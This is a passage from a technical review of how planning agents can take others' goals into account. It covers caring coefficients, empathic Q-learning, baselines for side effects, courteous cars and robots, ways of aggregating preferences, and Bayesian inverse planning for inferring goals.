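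Another experiment varied the caring coefficient $\alpha_2$. Agents make boxes in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. With $\alpha_2=0$, the first agent leaves with the key and the second cannot make a box. Once $\alpha_2$ rises above 0, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which takes few or no extra steps. At higher settings, it also brings extra materials to the factory for the second agent. This takes the first agent more steps than it saves the second, so the average reward of the two falls. The behavior follows from the formula, under which an agent with $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=10$ will, ignoring discounting, take up to ten steps to save another agent one.

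The same arithmetic applies when the agent only cares whether others can start a task. In another test, five agents may need a key to a mail room, and the acting agent can leave it in any of three places. Two of the five have access to the nearest place, four to the next, and all five to the farthest. The agent uses the nearest place with $\alpha_2=1$, the next with $\alpha_2=5$, and the farthest with $\alpha_2=25$. At $\alpha_2=5$, raising the share of agents with access to the key from 40% to 80% is worth two steps to the acting agent.

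Caring more about one agent can hurt another. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the acting agent a shortcut through a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks across it. If the agent gives the owner's interests a weight of 1, it walks round. If the weight is 10, the agent accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, because keeping out one later walker is now worth 200 to it. The later walker, whose interests the agent weighs equally with its own, then has to take the long way round.

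The choice of $F$ matters most when many agents want the same thing. Six agents who enter by different doors all want to play with a doll, and one of them has to decide where to leave it. With no added reward, that agent takes the doll away. If it imagines itself as the next player, it leaves the doll by its own door. With the average function, it puts the doll near the majority. With the worst case, it puts the doll where the longest walk any agent would face is as short as possible. With the capped average, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make the walk longer for one agent and the others' gains would not count.

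Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the acting agent the correct value function in most of these experiments, and a short list of possibilities in the doll experiment. The other agents followed fixed policies and moved only after the acting agent had finished. The results therefore show what a considerate agent does once it knows what others want and can do, and the kitchen table example shows how much depends on that knowledge.

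### Putting oneself in the other's place

Imagining oneself in another's place is still tempting, because it needs no information about what the other agent wants. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried a direct version, inspired by the golden rule. Their agent learns $Q(s,a)$, the future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then constructs a state $s^{\text{emp}}$ in which it and the other agent have swapped positions, and uses its own $Q$ to judge how good that would be. The training target for its actual decisions mixes the two:

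$$y^{\text{emp}}=\beta\,y+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s^{\text{emp}},a')$$

Here $y$ is the usual target for the agent's own reward, and $\beta$ sets how selfish the agent is, from considering only the other agent at $\beta=0$ to considering only itself at $\beta=1$.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random, and when they collide, either may get hurt. The robot earns 1 for each step it survives. A selfish robot does well by hurting the cat, because the cat is the only danger and leaves the room once injured. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but hurt the cat less often, and eventually found ways to survive without harming it. In another test, a robot and a person collect batteries, and each battery is worth less to its collector than the one before. They split the batteries most equally when the robot weighed both sides equally. At a selfishness of 0.25,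 the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

Both tests suit the method because the other agent's rewards resemble the robot's. Collisions hurt both the cat and the robot, and the experimenters gave the person the same schedule of diminishing rewards as the robot. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which wouldn't benefit a cat, and that two people can disagree about whether a food is disgusting. They suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the robot can learn where its empathy is wrong.

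Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to avoid assuming that others share the agent's task. Their agent generates many random reward functions and learns from its own experience how valuable each state would be under each of them. It then estimates whether an action would raise or lower these values from the other agent's position, compared with doing nothing at that step. It gains reward if they rise on average and loses reward if they fall. A separate penalty applies when an action lowers the values from the agent's own position.

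The test is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's explicit task is only to reach a target quickly. The grid contains vats, and smashing one may open a shortcut or free a trapped person. When a vat with nobody inside stood on the shortest path, the trained agent left 99.2% of vats intact, compared with 3.8% for an agent without the added rewards. When the trapped person was off the route, the trained agent rescued them 99.8% of the time, but it never did so without the term for the other's position. Bussmann and colleagues' method did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

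Using random rewards removes the assumption that the other agent wants what the acting agent wants, but it still assumes that the other agent can do whatever the acting agent can, because the acting agent learns all these values from its own moves. This isn't a problem in the vat world, where the acting agent also gets stuck if it walks into a vat, and so learns the value of being trapped. But a tall agent trained this way would have no reason to keep the salt off the top shelf, even if the other agent couldn't reach it there.

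### Which world to compare with

Tong and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing, while the capped average compares the final state with the starting state. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Suppose Ruth comes into a clean kitchen, worth 8.1 to Tom as before. While she is cooking, Ana dirties his pan, which she would have done whatever Ruth did, and this alone would lower the value to 7.29. Ruth then walks out and leaves the fridge open, and the value drops to 0. If she had devoted herself to helping Tom, she could have left his dinner on a plate, ready to eat, which would be worth 10.

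| Baseline | Value to Tom | Tom's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Ruth had never acted | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Ruth had skipped her last step | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth had done her best for Tom | 10 | 10 |

Comparing with **the starting state** penalizes Ruth for things she didn't do. Of the 8.1, Ana's dirty pan accounts for 0.81. Ruth could also protect her score by keeping Ana out of the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues tested for such interference in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a person who will eat it. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible, with no baseline, took the sushi off the belt in every episode. A starting-state baseline would give it the same incentive, because the dish was there at the start. This baseline can also miss a loss. If a friend drops off eggs for Tom while Ruth is cooking and she uses them, he is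 no worse off than when she came in.

**The world in which the agent never acted** removes most of these errors. Krakovna and colleagues run an imaginary copy of the agent that does nothing from the beginning, for as many steps as the real agent has taken. They then ask how quickly each of the two could complete a possible future task. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the copy needs $n'$, and the world contains no chance events, the agent's credit for that task is

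$$\min\big(\gamma^{n},\gamma^{n'}\big)$$

The agent therefore earns nothing extra for doing better than the copy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in such a world, doing nothing earns at least as much of this credit as any other policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. With this baseline and an exact calculation, the agent left the sushi alone in every episode. With a neural network instead of the exact calculation, it interfered 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the baseline. The agent was also less careful about side effects when it used the network. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the agent using the network still caused about one side effect per episode.

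The never-acted baseline creates a bad incentive when the agent's task is to prevent a loss. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for removing a vase from a belt before it falls off and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting its reward, the agent can bring the world closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt. The researchers suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back. The problem is milder for a planner that considers only Tom's dinner. If his chicken would have spoiled in a power cut and Ruth moves it to a cool box, she has no incentive to ruin it afterwards, but she can eat it without penalty because he would have had none if she had never acted.

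Chance complicates the comparison further. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The planner should not stop the person in that one case, and should not break the vase itself in the other nine. To judge its effect fairly, the planner has to compare what happened with what would have happened given the same luck, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

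**The world in which the agent skipped this one step** is the baseline Tong and colleagues chose, because the starting-state baseline penalises changes the agent didn't cause, and the never-acted baseline can penalise it repeatedly for the lasting effect of a single action. The skipped-step baseline never penalises doing nothing. But if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing at the moment of impact, so the comparison at that step shows no difference. The usual fix is to simulate both worlds forward when the agent lets go, which reveals the coming damage.

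Krakovna and colleagues show that this repair isn't enough. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once it is outside, though, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. The same problem arises with Ruth's fridge, which is why the table shows a loss of 0. The vat experiments could not expose this weakness, because a vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it.

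**The best the other could have had** is one of three baselines that Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, tried for a robot car that shares the road with a human driver. They add a courtesy term to the car's costs:

$$C^{\text{court}}=\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_H$ is the human's cost given what the robot does. $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the human could have had in an alternative world where the robot is either absent, driving only to help the human, or carrying on as it was. The robot gets no bonus for making the human better off than in that world.

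In simulated lane changes, all three alternatives gave the same result, because the human would have kept a steady speed in each. As the weight on courtesy rose, the robot left a larger gap when it merged, or merged behind the human instead. The alternatives gave different results when the human wanted to turn right and the robot was coming straight on from the left. The human could turn at once if the robot were absent or fully helpful, so a courteous robot using either baseline brakes. If the robot simply carried on, the human would have to slow down anyway, so a robot using that baseline goes first, since this leaves the human no worse off.

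If the baseline is a fully helpful planner, every favour not done counts as a loss. In one simulation, a robot car stuck behind an obstacle backed up to block a car behind it until a human driver had passed. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on a real road. By the same standard, Ruth would frustrate Tom whenever she didn't cook for him, which removes the difference between frustrating someone and failing to help. A baseline in which the planner carries on as before has the opposite fault, because it counts no loss when a car that is already driving aggressively continues to do so.

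In these simulations the robot knew the human's cost function. Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in real traffic, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used both to predict the other 53. The paths predicted with the courtesy term were closer to the drivers' actual paths. The improvement probably reflects more than drivers leaving gaps for fear of a collision, because both cost functions already included distance to surrounding cars.

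The never-acted baseline comes closest to what we need for judging whether Ruth has frustrated Tom, because it considers what he could have had without her. Someone still has to decide what "not acting" means, which is easy for a cook who could have stayed in bed but hard for a car at speed. Krakovna and colleagues assume this default is given and leave the choice to later work.

### Robots that leave the kitchen ready

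A planner can also do without a baseline and minimise everyone's expected costs. Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, did this for simulated robots that share a home or a restaurant and receive tasks one at a time. Nobody resets the rooms between tasks, so a dirty bowl stays where the last robot left it. When a robot gets a task, the planner does the following:

1. It generates several plans that complete the task but leave objects in different places or conditions.
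2. For each plan, it predicts what every robot's next task would cost from the state left behind.
3. It adds these predictions to the cost of the plan itself and picks the plan with the lowest total.

Calculating the predictions exactly would mean solving every possible next task for every candidate plan. Talukder and colleagues instead train a separate neural network for each robot, using the costs of tasks that robot may receive. If a robot cannot reach a shelf, states with its tools on that shelf have higher costs in the training data, so the network's predictions reflect the robot's limits as well as its tasks. The method therefore handles the high-shelf case, which an agent gets wrong when it imagines itself in the other's place, provided that somebody supplies the list of tasks, their probabilities and a model of what each robot can do.

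In the restaurant, only the cook can use the stove, only the cleaner can wash cookware, and only the server can serve food. A robot that gets stuck can call an idle colleague, at a cost of 100 seconds. Over 200 sequences of 30 tasks, the average cost of a task was:

| Planner | Seconds per task |
|---|---|
| Considers only the current task | 377 |
| Also considers its own next task | 321 |
| Considers everyone's next task, one joint network | 313 |
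| Considers everyone's next task, one network per robot | 299 |

Talukder and colleagues report savings of 20.5% over the planner with no foresight and 6.7% over the planner that looks ahead only for itself. Most of the improvement, 56 of the 78 seconds saved, therefore comes from looking ahead at all. In the home, where two robots had the same abilities but different duties, the corresponding savings were 10.4% and 4.5%.

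The benefit of considering others also depends on the time penalty for getting stuck, which the experimenters set. In a shorter test with no penalty for calling for help, the self-interested planner did as well as the courteous one, at 244 and 246 seconds. With a 300-second penalty per call, the self-interested planner took 399 seconds and the courteous one took 352.

The considerate action depended on who else was there. A cleaner working alone moved a dirty bowl to the nearest counter. With the cook present, it washed the bowl and put it in a cabinet near the stove. With the server present instead, it left the clean bowl on a cart, and with both present, at the sink.

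Talukder and colleagues also gave an otherwise idle cleaner 100 seconds after every two tasks to make the restaurant easier for the cook and the server to work in. The average time taken fell from 507 seconds to 263. The comparison was with a restaurant that had no cleaner, so the difference measures the value of adding a worker who knows what the others need, not the value of consideration alone.

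Because this planner only adds up costs, a saving for the cook can offset a loss to the server, just as Ana's gain cancelled Tom's loss under the average function. That may be fine for robots with a single owner who cares about the total, but roommates have no such owner, and a planner would have to justify Tom's loss to him.

### Comparing one agent's loss with another's

The restaurant planner can add up losses because it measures them all in seconds, but rewards have no such common unit. If someone multiplied all of Tom's rewards by ten, he would cook exactly as before, but his losses would weigh ten times as much in Ruth's calculation. She could not learn which scale was right by watching him cook. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this as a general problem. The caring coefficients could correct for differences in scale, but the right values may be hard to find.

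One possible correction gives each agent's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. But this assumes that every agent has the same amount at stake. If all Ana ever wants from the kitchen is a biscuit, losing it counts as much as Tom going without dinner.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a planner follows the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out this argument for adding up utilities and questions aggregating preferences on practical, political and foundational grounds. Ruth's immediate difficulty is that the theorem doesn't specify the weights. The capped average also fails the theorem's unanimity condition, since a change that improves the kitchen for both Tom and Ana scores no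 higher than leaving it alone.

Giving priority to the worst-off doesn't avoid the problem. Alamdari and colleagues suggest judging a policy by the agent with the lowest expected return, or giving larger caring coefficients to agents with lower returns. In either case, the planner has to know who is worse off, and multiplying one agent's rewards by ten can change who that is.

A planner can also use only each agent's ranking of the options, which stays the same when the agent's rewards change scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats whole policies as the options, each described by how often it takes each action in each state. There are infinitely many policies, so the method measures their volume instead of counting them. A policy's place in an agent's ranking depends on the share of possible policies that the agent likes less. The planner can then apply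 voting rules such as approval voting or the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

Individual rankings can be hard to combine into a group ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a theorem by Kenneth Arrow that shows why. Arrow required that a group ranking respect unanimous preferences and that its order of any two options depend only on how individuals order those two. With three or more options, the only rules that always satisfy both conditions make one person a dictator, so practical voting rules have to give up one of the conditions.

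A ranking of a few options also doesn't show how much each person has at stake. Suppose Tom wants the pan on the low shelf because otherwise he goes without dinner, and Ana wants it on the high shelf because that saves her a step. If those are the only two options, their votes tie, even though Tom has more to lose.

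## Inferring a goal from what an agent does

In most of the experiments so far, the designers gave the acting agent the other agents' goals or value functions. Ruth hasn't been given Tom's, but she can watch what he does. People usually take a fairly direct route to what they want, so she can ask which goal would make his actions a sensible plan. Researchers call this **inverse planning** because it reverses ordinary planning, which goes from a goal to actions.

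### From goals to actions and back

Ruth starts with a **hypothesis set**, the list of goals she considers possible. Each goal $g$ has a prior probability $P(g)$, which is how likely she thinks it is before Tom does anything. Once she has seen him take the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, Bayes' rule gives her the new probability:

$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_t\mid g)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Ruth works out the right-hand side for every goal on her list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. A goal that isn't on the list gets no probability, however well it would explain what Tom does.

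The last factor is the probability that Tom would act this way if he wanted $g$. To calculate it, Ruth needs a model of how he chooses his actions. The most common model makes an action likelier if it starts a cheaper plan:

$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta Q_g(a')}}\;\propto\;e^{-\beta Q_g(a)}$$

$Q_g(a)$ is the cost of the best plan for goal $g$ that starts with action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions Tom could take. Lower values of $Q$ are better here, unlike in the experiments on empathy, where $Q$ was a future reward. Researchers call this formula the Boltzmann rule or the softmax rule. For several actions in a row, Ruth multiplies their probabilities.

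Suppose Tom comes to a junction in a corridor. He wants to reach either A or B, and Ruth considers them equally likely. If he steps right, his best plan costs 4 for A and 6 for B. If he steps left, it costs 6 for A and 4 for B. With $\beta=1$:

$$P(\text{right}\mid A)=\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}}\approx 0.88\qquad P(\text{right}\mid B)=\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-4}}\approx 0.12$$

Tom steps right. Since the priors are equal, the probability that he wants A is $0.88/(0.88+0.12)=0.88$. If he takes another step right with the same gap in costs, Ruth compares $0.88^2$ with $0.12^2$, and the probability of A rises to 0.98.

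Only the difference between the costs matters. If A were ten steps further away, the two plans for A would cost 14 and 16, and the result would be the same. A distant goal is therefore no less likely than a near one, as long as Tom isn't taking a detour to reach it.

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably Tom picks the more efficient plan. At $\beta=0$ he moves at random, so Ruth learns nothing from a step right and A stays at 0.50. One step right raises A to 0.73 at $\beta=0.5$ and to 0.998 at $\beta=3$. If Ruth sets $\beta$ too high and Tom has only stepped aside to let someone pass, she will be almost certain of the wrong goal. If she sets it too low, she may still be unsure what he wants to cook when she has to decide whether to use the eggs.

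The prior matters most when Ruth has seen little of what Tom does. If Tom rarely goes to A at this hour and Ruth starts with a probability of only 0.1 that A is his goal, his first step to the right raises that probability to 0.45 and his second raises it to 0.86.

The calculation has to use Tom's own costs. Say his pan is on a top shelf he can't reach, and he walks away from it to fetch a stool. His walk is the first step of the only plan that works for him. But a calculation using the costs for Ruth, who can reach the shelf without a stool, would count the walk as evidence that he doesn't want the pan.

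### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, seen from above, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the models, a straight step had a penalty of 1 and a diagonal step $\sqrt2$. Standing still also had a penalty of 1, because an agent with a goal is supposed to keep moving towards it.

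In some mazes, a solid wall stood in the alien's way, so it had to go round whether it was heading for A or B, and the participants rated those two goals about equally likely. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to B. If the alien still went round, the participants thought B less likely. The alien made the same movements in both cases, so the ratings differed because of the route it had not taken. A planner can take that route into account only if it works out what else the agent could have done.

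Baker and colleagues compared four models with the participants' ratings. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal, so any detour is noise. In another, it may change its goal after any step. In a third, it may visit one other place, a subgoal, on the way to its final goal. The last uses only the latest step, on the assumption that the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards.

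The researchers ran two more experiments with the same models. In one, 16 people watched a whole path and then rated what the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times and predicted how it would get there from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgment, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

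| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-step model did almost as well as the best model at the first task, because all four models gave similar answers on most paths. Their answers differed when an alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it and its latest steps pointed equally at A and B. The participants remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the latest-step model gave the two about the same rating. If the alien then turned clearly towards B, the participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher rating, because it weighted all the earlier evidence as heavily as the turn.

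In the junction example, suppose Tom takes two steps right and then two steps left, with the same gap in costs each time. If Ruth assumes that his goal never changes, she still gives A a probability of 0.88 after his first step back, and 0.50 after his second. If she instead allows a one-in-four chance after each step that he drops his goal and picks A or B again at random, her probability for A is 0.43 after the first step back and 0.10 after the second. Baker and colleagues also got their best fit in the first experiment with a one-in-four chance of a change. When people looked back over a whole path, the best-fitting chance was higher, at 0.65.

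The third experiment showed a drawback of allowing for changes in goal. Each alien had one visible goal, and some aliens took a detour through the same spot every time, wherever they started. Participants came to expect the detour, more strongly when it was long and when they had seen it from several starting points. Only the subgoal model predicted the detour. The changing-goal model treats a detour as a passing change of mind, so it predicts more arbitrary changes in future, and the fixed-goal model always predicts the shortest path.

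To avoid frustrating others, a planner also needs to know their subgoals. Someone who always goes home by way of the market is probably buying food there. Closing the market street would spoil that plan even if the person could still get home, and a planner that had inferred only the goal of getting home would miss this.

No single model of goals matched people's judgments best in every experiment, but the model that did best in each experiment also made the displayed paths most probable. Baker and colleagues suggest that people use Bayes' rule at two levels, to decide what kind of goal an agent has and then which goal of that kind. A planner could do the same instead of assuming one kind of goal in advance.

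These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy in inferring an agent's goal. The researchers drew the paths themselves, and in the first two experiments they also told participants which goals were possible. Ruth would have to work out the possible goals herself. The models also assume that the alien knows the whole maze, an assumption dropped in the next section.

### Goal inference with an ordinary planner

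The maze was 17 squares wide and 9 high, small enough for a computer to work out the distance to each goal from every square. A kitchen full of movable objects has far too many states for that. In *Plan recognition as planning* (2009) and a probabilistic version published in 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner instead used standard planning programs, which find one good plan from the current state without covering every other state.

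For each possible goal, the observer runs the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the actions the observer has seen, in the order they happened. The other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If $c(g,O)$ is the cost with the observed actions $O$ and $c(g,\bar O)$ the cost without them, then

$$P(O\mid g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,[c(g,O)-c(g,\bar O)]}}$$

Bayes' rule then works as before. For A, the cost is 4 if the first step at the junction is to the right and 6 if it isn't, which again gives 0.88.

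Suppose Ruth sees Tom take eggs out of the fridge, and thinks he is equally likely to want an omelette or fried chicken. Making an omelette takes 4 units of effort if he uses these eggs and 20 if he doesn't, because he would have to go out and buy some. Making fried chicken takes 5 units if he takes out the eggs and 4 if he leaves them alone. With $\beta=1$, the probability that he takes the eggs is almost 1 if he wants an omelette and 0.27 if he wants chicken. The probability that he wants an omelette therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.79. The probability that he wants chicken is still 0.21 because taking out the eggs adds only 1 unit of effort, and he might just be moving them out of the way.

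This method needs only a description of what Tom can do and a list of what he might want, not a record of his past behavior. Klassen and colleagues' test for blocked goals also relied on a standard planner, so the same description of the kitchen could be used both to infer Tom's goal and to check whether Ruth's plan blocks it.

But the method gives the wrong answer when a plan fails and the agent can no longer reach its goal. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that it assumes the goal is always achievable. Suppose Tom takes out his last egg and drops it, and the shops are shut. No plan that includes what he has just done can end in an omelette, so the method gives an omelette infinite cost and zero probability of being his goal, even though anyone watching would say that he wanted one and was unlucky.

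A planner that loses track of a goal once it becomes unachievable can fail to notice that it has frustrated another agent. Suppose Ruth lets the chicken spoil and only then infers what Tom wants. Because he can no longer plan for chicken, she would rule it out as his goal and not see that she had frustrated him.

### Agents that plan a few steps ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues get round this by changing the model of the agent. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent in effect knows the cost of every plan and sometimes picks the wrong action anyway. In their model, the agent doesn't know all the costs, because it stops planning early. It chooses its actions as follows:

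1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will consider before it stops. Middling budgets are the most common.
2. It considers promising states first, with some randomness. A state is promising if the cost of getting there, plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, is low.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan to the last state it considered.
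4. It plans again when it reaches the end of the partial plan or when something unexpected happens.

An agent like this can make its own goal unreachable. One of the test worlds is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. If the gem the agent wants is behind two doors and it plans only as far as the first, it may use its key there to get closer to the gem, then get stuck at the second door with no key in reach. This mistake is likely under the new model for an agent that wants that gem, but unlikely under the Boltzmann rule, so the new model can treat it as strong evidence about the goal.

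The observer has to consider many possible partial plans as well as many goals, and an exact calculation would take too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore use an approximation they call Sequential Inverse Plan Search:

1. The program creates a large number of hypotheses, each with one possible goal.
2. When the agent moves, the program extends a hypothesis only if its partial plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
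3. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what the agent has just done.
4. If most of the weight ends up on a few hypotheses, it can drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped earlier, or replan from the point where a hypothesis went wrong.

A goal's probability is its share of the total weight. The program doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance, so most steps need little new planning.

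In one example, an agent that wants a blue gem picks up a key, but the program can't yet identify which of the three gems the agent wants. The program rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it, and identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent opens the first of the two doors ahead. This inference is correct even though the agent can no longer get the blue gem by then.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in four simulated worlds: the gem maze, a taxi that has to deliver a passenger, a set of lettered blocks that an agent stacks to spell a word, and a computer network under attack, where the goals were different sets of attacks on its servers. They compared their program with two versions of the Boltzmann rule. One estimated costs from randomly sampled states. The other had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the agent's whole path beforehand, so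 it could concentrate on states along that path. The table shows how often each program ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

| World | Goals | Short-sighted planner | Boltzmann, random states | Boltzmann, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Word blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Network attack | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

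The older method with random states did best in the taxi world, which has only 125 states. It did no better than guessing in the gem maze and the network because it could not work out the costs in the time allowed, so those figures reflect the size of the calculation more than the quality of the model. The new program was also much faster in these two worlds, averaging 0.86 seconds per step in the gem maze, compared with 154 seconds for the older method, and 28 seconds per step in the network, compared with almost 18 minutes.

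In every world, the version that knew the path ranked the true goal first more often than the new program did, but it can't work on an agent that is still moving. However, outside the taxi world, the new program gave the true goal a considerably higher probability, for example 0.90 against 0.45 in the word blocks.

The test favoured the new program in another way, because many of the paths came from simulated agents built on the same short-sighted model as the program, with the same settings. So the researchers also tried it on paths from five people, 30 from each. It ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the word blocks. Its lowest score was 43%, in the word blocks, for simulated agents that judged their progress very crudely and so behaved almost at random.

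### How people read mistakes

A pilot study with eight people suggested that the short-sighted model also matches human judgment better. The model's correlation with the average human judgment was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann rule with the path known. The study used ten paths in the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed.

Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), in which the agent could make two more kinds of mistake. It could slip, for instance by dropping a block in the wrong place, and it could briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer". The researchers analysed the judgments of 18 people in the gem maze and 27 in the word blocks, with 16 paths in each world. Participants in both groups earned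 more money the more probability they gave to the true goal.

In one maze, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors and uses its key on the first door without collecting the two other keys available. The participants recognised its goal as soon as it opened that door, even though they could see that it would never reach the gem. The short-sighted model inferred the same goal. The Boltzmann rule then lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem, because the agent could still reach the yellow one without a key.

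A planner that relies on the Boltzmann rule when acting near this agent would make sure to leave the yellow gem within reach, although the agent doesn't want it. It would also have no reason to leave a spare key by the second door, even though only that key could still get the agent what it wants.

Misspellings led the Boltzmann rule to a similar error. When the agent had stacked "paer", participants already took the goal to be "pear". The rule rated words like "reap" as more likely, because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves than turning it into "pear".

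Over all the paths, the full model correlated with human judgments at 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 in the word blocks, the best result in both worlds. In the gem maze, though, simpler models that allow only for slips matched people slightly better on paths that contained only slips, but did much worse on paths with bad plans. In the word blocks, the Boltzmann rule did well even when the agent had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, so they looked like slips. Modelling how an agent plans therefore helps an observer most when the agent's mistakes take many moves to undo or can't be undone.

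Participants could often infer the goal even when they couldn't say what had gone wrong. The researchers asked each person about the last two paths they had seen. People noticed a mistake in 81% of the gem paths that contained one and in 70% of the word paths that did, but they correctly identified slips in the word blocks only 20% of the time. Ruth may be able to see that Tom has lost what he wanted just by knowing his goal, but she needs to know what went wrong to tell whether she caused it.

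### When there are too many plans to consider

A goal that Tom can reach in dozens of ways is harder to infer, because Ruth would have to compare dozens of plans for each goal on her list. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, studied how people infer goals in such cases. Their agent moves around a grid, collecting coloured parts to build an item. Each kind of part comes in several colours and lies in several places, so the agent can take many routes to build the same item. The researchers showed 47 participants part of a route and asked them to rate four items the agent might be building.

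The full calculation considers every set of parts that would make each item and evaluates whether the agent's route so far was efficient. If the agent picked up a red square when another red square would have suited a particular item better, that item becomes less likely to be the goal, even if the agent is now close to finishing it. Nakahashi and Yamada proposed a simpler rule that gives more weight to plans that are easy to predict from where the agent is now, meaning those with little left to do, and less weight to whether the agent could have started better.

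The simpler rule had a correlation of 0.916 with the average human rating, compared with 0.765 for the full calculation. The more kinds of part the agent still had to collect, the worse the full calculation matched people's ratings. Some participants' ratings, however, were closer to the full calculation than to the simpler rule.

The researchers laid out the parts so that the two methods would disagree, so the difference is probably smaller in ordinary situations. The study also used only nine routes. For a planner, it matters more whose shortcuts it copies. If Tom himself overlooks the better-placed red square, a planner using the full calculation will misread him, and the simpler rule may do better. If he has considered all the routes and only the observer finds them hard to keep track of, copying the observer's shortcut would throw away good evidence. The study tested observers, so it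 can't show which case is more common.

### Building the model from a description

In all these studies, researchers wrote the model of the agent and its surroundings by hand, including what the agent could do, how much effort each action took and what it might want. Someone would have to write a new model for each new kitchen. People often learn such things by being told. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who tends to get hungry around midnight and keeps chocolate on the highest pantry shelf. Someone who knows this can make sense of a few glimpses of the friend fumbling in a dark kitchen.

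Their system, LIRAS, uses a language model that can also process images, but only to set up the problem:

1. The language model reads a description of the situation and translates the rules into the kind of formal description that a planning program can use.
2. It writes a model of the agent, including its possible goals, what it can see and what it may believe.
3. It turns each picture of the scene into a formal state, one grid square at a time, and the system works out the agent's actions from the changes.
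4. A separate program does the inverse planning. It uses a Boltzmann rule for actions and an extended version of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' search.

If the code from the first steps fails to run, the system tries again until it gets a version that works.

Ying and colleagues tested this on gem mazes with changed rules. In one maze, a player takes a few steps up and turns right, towards a blue key. When each key opens only one door, people think the player most likely wants gem B, because a player who wanted gem A would have gone for the nearer keys on the left. When a key can open any number of doors of its colour, people see the same movements but rate A and B about equally likely, because the blue key now opens both doors on the way to A. LIRAS's ratings shifted in the same way, but the language models that answered the question directly still mostly picked B.

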